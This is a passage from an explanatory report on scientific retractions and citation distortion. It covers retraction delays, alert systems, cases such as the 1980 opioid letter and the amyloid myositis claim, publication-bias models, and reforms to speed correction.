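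| Retraction at the end of | Citations already made | Citations prevented | Citations still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 7 | 34 | 23 |
| Year 5 | 36 | 17 | 11 |
| Year 7 | 52 | 7 | 5 |

A retraction prevents more than half of the citations if it comes after two years, but only about a quarter if it comes after five. Half of the retractions in Furman's sample came within two years, well before the peak that Studd and colleagues observed. Papers that cited the work before its retraction also stay in print unchanged.

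Lateness can't fully explain the Asemi result, because a late notice should still reduce the citation rate from then on. The type of notice probably matters too. Only 23 of the 102 notices were retractions, so a moderate effect of retraction itself could easily have gone undetected. Studd and colleagues commented under the Retraction Watch article that the publishers Springer Nature and Thieme had put many editors' notes on article webpages where indexing services didn't pick them up. A researcher who found one of those papers through a database would have seen no warning.

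Jodi Schneider, who also worked on the study of citation contexts, doubts that the result applies generally. Studd and colleagues think it does, since the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. One careless publisher is therefore unlikely to be responsible, but all the papers came from one author. The larger studies with controls are better evidence about retractions, while the Asemi study is more informative about expressions of concern and editors' notes.

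### Why authors miss the notice

In 2024 a University of Oxford project called RetractoBot emailed researchers who had cited retracted papers. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre report in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article* that 81% of the 15,667 who answered a survey question had not known about any of the retractions in their email. The project delivered nearly 247,000 emails, so the respondents are a small minority and may be unrepresentative. Some may also have cited the paper before its retraction. Still, ignorance on that scale would explain most of the cases in citation studies where a paper cites retracted work without mentioning the retraction.

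*Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) examined 238 documents that cited retracted papers and found that the vast majority cited them positively, even though the publisher's website clearly marked the papers as retracted. Many of the citing authors had presumably not checked the website recently.

Researchers often have no reason to suspect that a paper they cite has been retracted. Someone who downloaded a paper in 2015 can cite it from the saved file in 2020, and a file saved before the retraction isn't labeled as retracted. Cor and Sood cite a 2012 study that found 1,340 retracted articles in personal libraries on Mendeley, a program that stores papers and formats references. Retracted papers also remain on university and laboratory websites, where publishers can't label them.

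Other authors may copy the reference from another article's list without ever opening the paper or visiting the publisher's page. It is hard to tell how common this is, because a copied reference looks the same as one from an author who read the paper.

Databases can lose the link between a retraction notice and its paper. Cor and Sood used details from 4,085 retraction notices to search for the retracted articles in Web of Science, a large citation index, and could not find 309 of them. The notices did not give titles in a consistent form. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article described a similar failure with 47 papers that one journal had retracted. Each paper's reference carried a warning if the reader downloaded it individually. When the reader exported all 47 from Web of Science at once, the word "retracted" appeared only in an obscure field, and the reference manager EndNote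 did not show its usual alert.

Some citing papers are already in press when the retraction appears. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of medical journals in which the median time from submission to publication was 224 days and the longest was 1,034. Publication delays can therefore explain many citations in the first year after a retraction and a few in the next two, but not the continued citation of the stem-cell paper eleven years later.

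Specialists seem to notice retractions. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) found in *Retractions* that after a retraction, other papers on related topics lost about 6% of their citations. The loss was concentrated among the most closely related papers, and there was no broad loss when the reason for the retraction was plagiarism or a publisher's mistake. Researchers near the topic apparently respond to whether a retraction casts doubt on the findings, so many of the uncritical citations may come from authors who know the topic less well and mention the retracted paper in passing.

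### Retracted work in reviews, patents and Wikipedia

An unsound trial does more damage in a systematic review than in an ordinary reference list, as the ivermectin reviews showed. *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews* found that systematic reviews had cited 283 retracted papers 1,096 times. Retracted papers cited in reviews had taken an average of 7.0 years to be retracted, compared with 3.2 years for those that no review cited. A longer lag gives reviewers more time to include a paper before there is any warning.

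Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, traced 27 retracted trials in osteoporosis and neurology, all by one research group. They found 88 reviews and clinical guidelines that had used the trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88, 39 of them substantially. These proportions may not hold for other retracted trials, which may contribute less to the reviews that include them.

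Patents cite retracted papers too, but rarely. Retraction Watch reports on a study that found 401 such patents among the 136,162 US patents that cited any scientific paper, or about 0.3%. In 114 cases the retraction came after the patent was granted, and in 92 it came while the patent office was examining the application. In the other 195, the applicant could have known about the retraction before filing. A patent may cite a paper only as background, so these counts don't show how many inventions depend on unsound findings.

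*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added just over half (608) before the retraction, and another 237 after it without a warning in the text. Once a paper was both retracted and cited on the page, the median time until someone removed the citation or added a warning was 3.68 years. A third of these 845 problematic citations were still uncorrected in October 2024.

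Correction was slowest in the health and life sciences, where it arguably matters most. The median time to correction was about five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences, compared with 228 days in the physical sciences. Papers with more academic citations also took longer to correct. Shi and colleagues did not count a warning in the reference list as a correction, so some of the "uncorrected" citations had a warning that a careful reader could have found.

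### Do alerts and flags help?

Telling researchers that they have cited a retracted paper has so far changed little. DeVito and colleagues randomly divided nearly 16,000 retracted papers into two groups and emailed only researchers who had cited papers in the first group. Over the year of follow-up, new citations did not differ significantly between the groups. The emails went to people who had already cited the papers, and many of the next citations would come from others, so the result doesn't show that researchers ignore such warnings.

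Avenell and colleagues ran a more direct test, because the people they emailed could correct their own reviews. For 86 reviews and guidelines, they contacted the authors and sometimes the journal editor. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but did not increase the number of corrections. A year later, only nine publications had been corrected. Avenell and colleagues suggest marking the affected reviews until their authors resolve the problem.

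Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, has begun to look for retracted studies in its own reviews. It first added retraction flags to CENTRAL, its database of clinical trials, so that people preparing a review would see them. It then started checking its more than 9,500 published reviews against the Retraction Watch Database. According to Retraction Watch, the check quickly found dozens that included retracted studies, which Cochrane is now examining more closely. It is not yet known how many conclusions will change.

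The most encouraging evidence comes from Wikipedia, where a program called RetractionBot adds a warning to the reference list when a cited paper has been retracted. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected flagged citations at 2.3 times the rate of unflagged ones, after adjusting for other features of the paper and the page. The flags were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. But unlike an email, which relies on one busy author to act, the flag appears on the page that needs correcting, where any editor can act on it.

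Labeling the retracted paper itself may not be enough to reduce citations. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found no significant difference in later citations between papers with the word "retraction" in their titles and those without it. Both groups had a median of one later citation, which left little room for a difference.

Some reference managers now warn users when a saved paper has been retracted, which should help with copies downloaded before the retraction. DeVito and colleagues suggest that these alerts may already be reducing citations, but their trial could not detect this because the alerts would have affected both groups equally. The EndNote example shows that an alert fails if the database doesn't pass on the paper's status in the right form.

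Cor and Sood recommend that publishers check the reference lists of submitted manuscripts against a database of retractions. This would alert authors while they could still change the text, whichever copy of the retracted paper they had used. Journals would have to repeat the check just before publication to catch papers retracted during peer review.

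## How do citation chains turn weak evidence into accepted fact?

A weakly supported claim can become accepted as fact when authors cite the studies that support it and leave out the ones that don't, cite reviews in place of data, and drop the original researchers' caveats. After enough repeated citations, the claim has a long list of references but little more evidence than it had at the start. Checking reference lists would catch retracted papers, but it would miss a claim that became accepted through papers no journal has reason to retract.

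### A claim about amyloid in muscle

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced this process for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce amyloid beta, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established.

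Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers for statements about whether amyloid beta and its precursors are abnormally present in these patients' muscle fibres but not in those of people with other muscle diseases. He found 242 that discussed the question. He recorded the 675 citations they gave for their statements and classed each as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the question.

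Greenberg then compared ten papers that had examined patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four reported how many fibres were affected. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

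The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, while the six contrary papers received about two each. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, and its researchers never cited one of them again. Authors left out the contrary results, though nobody published a criticism of them.

Researchers who leave out contradictory studies may not do so deliberately. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, recalls giving talks on the genetics of children's language problems that cited three twin studies with similar results. For a year or two she did not mention a fourth study that disagreed, although she had collaborated with its authors and knew its findings well.

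Reviews then multiplied the apparent support. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. If ten papers cite a review, and the review cites four data papers, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths to the data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had only 21 citations and 28 paths. Path counts grow very quickly in any expanding literature, so the contrast between the two sides is more informative than the growth. About 95% of the paths ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data on the claim.

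Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim, using 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not discuss the order of events. Other authors cited contrary data as support. One study had found no amyloid beta or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three papers cited it as confirmation.

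Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals under the US Freedom of Information Act. Eight contained distortions of this kind, and some used them to justify the proposed research.

He showed that selective citation was enough to produce the imbalance. He simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time, and ranked the papers much as a search engine ranks web pages. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities. His study did not test whether the claim is true. He chose a single claim, so he can't say how often such an imbalance occurs, and another reader might classify some of the statements differently.

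### Five sentences on addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction is rare in such patients. They gave no information about people who take opioids at home for months or years, and did not mention following up any patients after discharge.

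*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time. Two reviewers independently assessed how each citing article described the letter. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

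Some of the 439 may have described the letter fairly, since it did report that addiction was rare among hospital patients. But the two counts add up to 930, which is 322 more than the total of 608 articles, so at least 322 articles (53%) must have used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning that its patients were in hospital. Some went much further, including one that, according to CBS News, described a group of pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

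According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations more than doubled in 1996, around the time the opioid OxyContin went on sale. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors about long-term use. Their count can't show how large that contribution was. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Its marketing may have influenced what doctors prescribed and what authors cited.

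The unsound claim was in the papers that cited the letter. The letter's own narrow conclusion may well be correct, so retracting it would have been the wrong remedy. The letter is only five sentences long and takes less than a minute to read, but the count did not appear until 37 years later.

Another idea about opioids, "pseudoaddiction", spread without being tested. The term, coined in 1989, implies that patients who seek more opioids may be undertreated for pain and not addicted. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) found that 224 articles had discussed it by 2014. Only 18 of them added to the idea or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, and none tested it empirically.

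### When negative results go unpublished

The contrary papers on amyloid were at least in print. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled what happens when many negative results never are. In their model, researchers test a single claim again and again until readers are sure enough to accept or reject it. If the claim is false, each test has a probability *a* of giving a false positive. Every positive result gets published, but a negative one gets published only with probability *r*. The positive share of published results about a false claim is then

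a / (a + r(1 − a))

Suppose researchers run 100 tests of a false claim at the usual false-positive rate of 0.05. On average, they get 5 positive and 95 negative results.

| Probability of publishing a negative result (*r*) | Positive results published | Negative results published | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 51% |

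Readers in the model see only the published results and don't realise that negative results are missing. They know the tests' error rates and use them to weigh each result correctly. If the tests have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a positive result is 16 times as likely when the claim is true (0.80 / 0.05), so readers multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16. A negative result is 4.75 times as likely when the claim is false (0.95 / 0.20), so they divide the odds by 4.75. After five positive and five negative results, a reader who started at even odds will put them at more than 400 to 1 in favour of the false claim.

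A reader who knew that *r* was 0.05 would draw the opposite conclusion from the same ten papers, five positive and five negative, and be practically certain that the claim was false. At that rate, about 99% of published results about a true claim would be positive, compared with 51% for a false one. Each positive result would therefore only about double the odds that the claim was true, while each negative result would divide them by about 39.

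Few readers can make this correction, because they usually cannot estimate *r* in their field. Trial registries allow a rough estimate. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published three as negative and five as if they were positive.

That rate of publication is close to the threshold below which belief in a false claim tends to grow with each new publication. With the error rates above, the model's equations imply that this threshold is about *r* = 0.09. Below it, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help, because the additional publications mislead readers too. If p-hacking raises the real false-positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, journals would have to publish about 60% of negative results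 to stop belief from growing.

The model leaves out several things that help keep false claims from being accepted in practice. Researchers may lose interest in a claim before anyone accepts it, and a false claim may conflict with other findings. Negative results may also become easier to publish once a claim is well known, because they are then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this last effect, far fewer false claims were accepted in the model. The research on genes and depression is consistent with negative results becoming easier to publish, though belief in the claimed link still outlasted the first failed replication by many years.

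A published result that nobody cites is almost as invisible as an unpublished one. In the amyloid network, a contrary paper received about 4% as many citations as a supportive one. A reader who learned about the claim by following citations was therefore in roughly the same position as a reader in the model with *r* at 0.04.

### How news of a retraction spreads

Even a clear refutation may not reach everyone who believes a claim. In *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2020) simulated how a false finding and its retraction spread through a group. Each person either has heard nothing, believes the finding or knows about the retraction. Every round, the simulation pairs a randomly chosen person with one of their contacts. Believers pass the finding on to people who haven't heard of it. People who know about the retraction mention it only to believers,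 since it would mean little to anyone else.

In this model, everyone who hears about the retraction accepts it. If people never stop sharing what they know, and everyone is connected at least indirectly, the retraction eventually reaches all the believers. But if people share news for only a limited time, some keep believing the finding permanently because they never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction. The model can therefore explain persistent false beliefs without assuming stubbornness or bias.

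Surprisingly, in simulations of the model where people shared news for 200 rounds, later retractions left fewer believers at the end. News of a retraction spreads more easily when more people already believe the finding. In a group of 100 where anyone can meet anyone, if one person believes the finding and one knows about the retraction, the chance that they meet in a given round is about 1 in 5,000. If the other 99 people all believe the finding, the person who knows about the retraction has a 1 in 50 chance of passing it on in each round.

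That is no reason for journals to wait. In the basic model, delay generally increased both how many people ever believed the finding and how long they believed it on average. In practice, doctors and researchers would be acting on it during that time.

Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested the related prediction that retractions work better for findings more people already know. They compared 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journal, field and year that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. In the five years after retraction, papers with more earlier citations lost more citations relative to their matches. The percentage loss was also larger for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with one to eight, though the differences between neighbouring groups were not significant.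 Retractions of highly cited papers also attracted more attention online. These results support the idea that news of a retraction spreads best among people who know the original, but the study didn't test the effect of delay.

LaCroix and colleagues also found that retractions worked better when they came from the source of the original finding. When two groups had few links between them, a retraction that started in one group was slower to reach believers in the other. If real communities behave this way, a failed replication published in a different field's journal may do little good, and the original journal should tell its own readers about it.

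The simulated people can't consult journals or search engines, and they can't hold a belief tentatively. Results from such models also depend on how the network is built. In an overview of the field, Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between network structure and belief as quite complex. The most practical suggestion is for a widely used source, such as a search engine, to keep displaying the retraction indefinitely. In the model, a source connected to everyone would eventually reach every believer.

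### Does a citation show that the author believes the claim?

Authors often cite papers that mattered little to them, which weakens the network studies' use of citations as a sign of belief. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. The respondents rated 54% of 17,154 references as having only minor or very minor influence. Such a citation may add only a sentence to the discussion section. The 608 citations of the letter about addiction could therefore greatly overstate how many researchers relied on it.

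This is a good reason not to treat a citation count as a count of believers, but it is a weaker defence of the citations themselves. The survey measured influence on research choices, and an author can fully believe a background statement that had no effect on the study's design. Readers also can't tell which references the author read closely. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes "rhetorical" citing, in which authors choose references to persuade readers and need not have read them closely, or at all. A paper becomes more persuasive as a reference the more often others cite it, so even citations from authors who have little belief in a claim can give it authority.

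Highly cited papers also tend to have more influence per citation. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a reference with one citation had a 6% chance of having had a major influence on the citing author, compared with 16% for one with 1,000 citations and 21% for one with 10,000. Quality could explain part of the difference. But they also ran an experiment that showed some authors a reference's citation count and hid it from others. Seeing the count lowered authors' opinion of papers in the less-cited half of their field. This effect would lower opinions of contrary papers with two citations each, even if their data were better.

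### How often do authors misstate their sources?

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had compared statements in medical papers with their cited sources. Of the 32,074 statements and references examined, an estimated 16.9% were wrong in some way. About 8% were major errors, typically statements the source did not support at all. Error rates varied widely between studies, with no sign of improvement since the 1980s.

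The total includes citations of a review for a result that first appeared elsewhere, which many of the studies counted as errors. These citations do less harm than false statements, but they turn a review into an authority for data it does not contain. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* (2026) examines the opposite practice, in which a writer learns about a paper from an intermediate source but cites only the original. If the intermediate source misdescribed the paper, the error then appears to come from the original.

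Small error rates can add up along a citation chain. If each retelling had an independent 8% chance of a major error and nobody went back to the source, about a third of claims would be seriously wrong after five retellings. But random errors would weaken some claims and strengthen others. Errors can turn a weak claim into an accepted fact only if they favour it, as they did in the amyloid papers and the citations of the 1980 letter. Baethge and Jergas did not measure whether the errors they counted strengthened or weakened the claims.

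Language models may add a bias toward supportive citations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models choose papers to cite and write replacements. The human authors had used 19.3% of their citations to criticise or contrast with earlier work, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the models. When the human sentence was critical, the models replaced it with a supportive one 12.5% to 31.1% of the time. They also chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the humans chose, which would make neglected contrary papers even harder to find.

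The models were given only the neighbouring sentences and a few details about the paper, which often didn't show whether the author meant to criticise anything. Researchers who use a model usually give it more context and can correct what it writes. All six models are also older than the best now available. The study is therefore better evidence of what these models do without guidance than of how much AI has already changed the citations in published papers.

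## Why is correction slow once someone has found the flaw?

Correction is slow largely because the burden falls on the people who can correct a paper, while the benefit goes to its readers. In September 2021 the journal *Scientific Reports* published a claim that an exploding asteroid had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, an ancient city near the Dead Sea. According to בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, the same journal published a paper in 2022 pointing out errors in the data analysis, but it did not retract the original until April 2025.

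Correction can be quick when anyone can confirm the flaw and nobody has to judge intent. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes three papers she found that claimed to detect lies from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. All three had used one of her public datasets, which contains no EEG recordings. A retraction decision came three days after someone pointed this out in a comment.

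### Authors and co-authors

A retraction can damage the reputation of an author's other work. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who did not. Citations of the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more citations than others, but only if the retraction involved misconduct.

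An official finding of misconduct damages a researcher's career far more. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014) studied researchers whom the US Office of Research Integrity had censured. Their output of papers fell by a median of 92%, and their funding also fell sharply.

Penalties this large presumably deter some fraud, but they also give an accused author a strong reason to fight a retraction. Honest authors may have less to fear. In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Lu, Jin and colleagues found that citations of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year after a retraction, but they found no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. Errors that authors report themselves are probably more innocent than others, so other authors can't be sure that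 reporting an error would spare them the loss.

Co-authors can sometimes force a retraction, as Surgisphere's did within two weeks, but it can also harm their careers. In *Costly collaborations*, Mongeon and Larivière (2016) followed 1,123 co-authors of 293 retracted papers and found more harm after fraud than after error, with first authors hit hardest and middle authors least. Even an author who asks for a retraction may have to wait. In November 2026 Retraction Watch reported that Elsevier was still investigating a plagiarism case a year after an author had requested a retraction.

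### Critics

Universities seldom reward researchers for exposing an error, and critics can face expensive lawsuits. Mother Jones' *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?* reports that Gino sued Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers for defamation, seeking at least $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims about a year later, in September 2024. By then supporters had raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' defence, help that few critics could count on.

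Critics who want to stay anonymous also depend on the journal not to name them. Retraction Watch's *A journal named a sleuth in a correction* (2026) describes a correction notice that included an email from the paper's authors naming their critic. She had not given permission, and the publisher called the disclosure an administrative error.

Many critics seem to prefer anonymity. PubMed Commons accepted only signed comments, and the US National Institutes of Health closed it in 2018 for lack of interest, according to Science Surf's *PubPeer should be merged into Pubmed (at some time point)*. PubPeer allows anonymous comments and now has more than half a million. PubMed Commons also accepted comments only from researchers with papers in PubMed, so anonymity may not explain the whole difference.

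Journals' own channels for criticism are often narrow or hard to find. Whamond (2026), in *Post-publication reviewing*, recalls reading the policies of psychology journals and finding that few said clearly whether they accepted critiques of published papers. In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) found that 37% of 330 leading journals from 22 disciplines accepted no critiques. The journals that accepted them often set a deadline, typically 12 weeks after publication. Such a deadline would have excluded almost every critic of the fabricated papers described earlier, because most needed years to find the evidence.

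Researchers rarely intervene even when others misrepresent their work. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) cites a survey of authors about inappropriate citations of their papers. Only 9.3% of respondents had ever contacted the citing authors, and 3.1% had contacted the journal's editor.

### Editors and publishers

An editor who takes up a complaint has to read the evidence, question the authors and perhaps find a statistician, usually while handling a full load of new submissions. STAT's *Why are journals so slow at corrections and retractions?* (2023) reports that editors are overwhelmed by allegations and lack the resources to handle them, and that a culture of fear surrounds corrections. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, argues that admitting to a flawed paper can also hurt a publisher's reputation and expose it to lawsuits from the accused researchers,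 according to Academica's *Journals need a new paradigm for article retractions*.

When Grey, Bolland and their colleagues complained about Asemi's trials, journals retracted some of the papers, added notices to others and left many unmarked. Some of the papers may have had worse problems than others, but since the complaints came from one team and concerned one researcher, differences between journals probably account for much of the variation. Oppenlaender likewise found that publishers' median retraction lags range from weeks to years.

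Public comments often come before action by a journal, but it is harder to show that they cause it. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that about 12,000 papers had PubPeer comments before a correction. More than 2,500 had comments before an expression of concern, with a median gap of 11 months. Some commenters also write to the journal privately, so the journal might have acted without the public comment. The same article describes a study that contacted nearly 100,000 authors. More than 10,000 had comments on their own papers, and the rest had cited a paper with comments. Fewer than 1% replied, too few to show how authors usually react.

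### Universities and funders

A university can seize laboratory notebooks, copy hard drives and question staff, which a journal can't. But it is investigating its own employee, and a finding of misconduct brings bad publicity and may put grants at risk. The university may therefore be tempted to ask few questions. SickKids, for example, first dealt with the codeine report by asking Koren and three co-authors whether they stood by it.

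Funders have a clearer interest in finding out, since they paid for the work. The US government can recover grant money obtained with false data. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle a case over fabricated results in grant applications and reports. The threat of such payments makes it riskier for a university to ignore a complaint, but it also makes it more expensive for the university to honestly conclude that fraud occurred.

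Misconduct investigations can be slow even when they have a deadline. South Korea's education ministry requires a decision within six months. According to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct cases remain unresolved for years in South Korea, data show* (2026), 49 of the 83 cases (59%) that the country's main research funder has overseen since 2021 missed that deadline, and 22 stayed open for more than a year. In more than half of the cases, the funder could not confirm when the preliminary inquiry began or ended, which makes a deadline almost impossible to enforce.

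### Do replications earn fewer citations?

Few researchers look for flaws by repeating studies. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) cites estimates that researchers replicate about 0.1% of studies in economics, 0.13% in education and 1% in psychology. A common explanation is that replications attract few citations, which matter to researchers' careers and journals' rankings.

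Coupé and colleagues collected 428 replications in economics and found that they averaged 3.2 citations a year, compared with 35.1 for the papers they replicated. But replicators tend to choose famous papers, which they could not have written instead, so this gap doesn't measure how many citations a researcher or journal gives up for a replication. Measuring that would require comparing replications with what the researcher would otherwise have written, or the journal would otherwise have published.

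Coupé and colleagues compared each replication's citations with those of other papers from the same year that cited the same original, other papers by the same authors from that year, and other papers in the same journal issue. In the first comparison, 51% of replications had fewer citations than the median paper in the comparison group, but 72% had fewer than the average. The average is higher because a few ordinary papers are cited very heavily, which rarely happens to replications.

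An author who wants a respectable number of citations loses little by choosing a replication, but one who hopes for a very highly cited paper loses more. Journals may have a slightly stronger reason to reject replications, since 58% of replications had fewer citations than the median paper in the same issue. This comparison covers only published replications. A researcher who can't publish a replication gets no citations for it, so attempting one probably reduces citations by more than the comparison suggests.

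Coupé and colleagues also found some evidence that replications get more citations when they don't fully support the original study. That rewards people for exposing errors, but it could also tempt replicators to exaggerate a failure.

### How weak methods can spread without anyone cheating

Incentives can also increase the number of unsound findings that need correcting. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, used a simulation to show how this could happen even if no researcher deliberately cuts corners. Their model contains 100 labs. Each has a level of *effort* between 1 and 100, which represents how careful its methods are. The simplest version, without replication, repeats four steps:

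1. Each lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort), so careful labs complete fewer studies.
2. The lab tests a new idea, which has a 10% chance of being true. It detects a true idea 80% of the time. If the idea is false, the probability of a false positive is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × effort).
3. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Each publication earns the lab a point.
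4. The oldest lab in a random group of ten closes. A new lab replaces it and copies the methods of the highest-scoring lab in another random group of ten, with small random changes.

These equations give careless labs a huge advantage in publications.

| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
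| 10 | 80 | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

All the labs begin with an effort of 75. A lab that happens to be slightly less careful publishes more, so new labs are more likely to copy it. Over many generations, effort falls to near its minimum.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model and made the penalty for a failed replication a hundred times as large as the reward for a new finding. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. One reason is that new labs copy the highest-scoring labs, which are the careless ones that were lucky enough to avoid a failed replication.

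The result depends on several assumptions. If journals published negative results too, selection would favour the least careful lab much more weakly, because it would publish only 1.6 times as many papers as a lab with an effort of 75, instead of nearly nine times as many. The decline could stop or reverse if universities hired people for the quality of their methods, since output would no longer decide whom new labs copy. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2021) changed the model so that labs could spend effort on theory to find ideas that were more likely to be true. High effort could then survive even without replication.

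Under the model's assumptions, publication pressure is enough to spread bad methods, but this doesn't establish how much it happens in real science. For evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected reviews of statistical power in the behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 24% and did not improve, despite decades of warnings. This fits the model, but habit and a shortage of money for larger samples could also explain it.

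### The case for taking time

Some delay protects innocent people. Honest trials can fail Carlisle's statistical tests, image compression can look like tampering, and a critic may misunderstand a method. Investigators need time to obtain the records, and the accused need time to answer. *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022), a study by Hao Peng and colleagues of how retracted papers spread online, concluded that journals retract too late to stop misinformation. But it also noted that retractions should remain rare and follow a careful investigation.

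Critics can also do harm. Sarigiannis (2026), in *An expert criticism on post-publication peer review platforms*, accuses PubPeer of encouraging "hyper-skepticism", which focuses on doubt instead of understanding, and asks for good-faith debate to be protected. Authors need a fair chance to reply, but a commenter's attitude doesn't show whether a blot contains copied bands.

These arguments are better reasons for taking time to judge a person than for delaying a warning about a paper. *PNAS* retracted the honesty-pledge paper about a month after Data Colada's analysis, although nobody had established who fabricated the data. An editor needs to know only whether readers can rely on the results. While an investigation continues, a journal can publish an expression of concern to warn readers without accusing anyone.

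### What have reforms achieved?

Registered reports have the clearest measured effect, although they prevent unsound findings more than they speed up correction. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An excess of positive results*, found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which may support their hypotheses less often than new studies do. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the format gets many negative results published that journals would otherwise reject or never see.

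Data-sharing rules work if journals enforce them. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, examined papers in the journal *Cognition* before and after it made sharing mandatory. The share with apparently reusable data rose from 6% (23 of 417) to 49% (85 of 174). Critics can start checking papers with usable data at once, but about half of the papers under the new rule still lacked it.

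Paying people to find errors is a newer approach. Mother Jones reports that Oransky has proposed rewards like the "bug bounties" that technology companies pay to people who find flaws in their code. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, began paying reviewers in 2024 to check published papers, with a bonus for finding serious errors. It needs the authors' cooperation, so it is better suited to finding honest mistakes than fraud.

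Critics can earn far more under US law. In December 2025, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million to settle a case about manipulated images in federally funded research. Sholto David, a biologist who had publicly criticised its papers, received about $2.6 million for bringing the case. Rewards of that size could attract many more critics, but only to federally funded research. There is not yet good evidence that either approach shortens the lag.

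New US rules on misconduct in federally funded health research took full effect in January 2026. They make clear that a university may tell journals about a case while it is still confidential, which should help editors warn readers sooner. But they also extend the time universities have for the initial inquiry from 60 to 90 days, and for the full investigation from 120 to 180 days. It is too early to measure the rules' effect.

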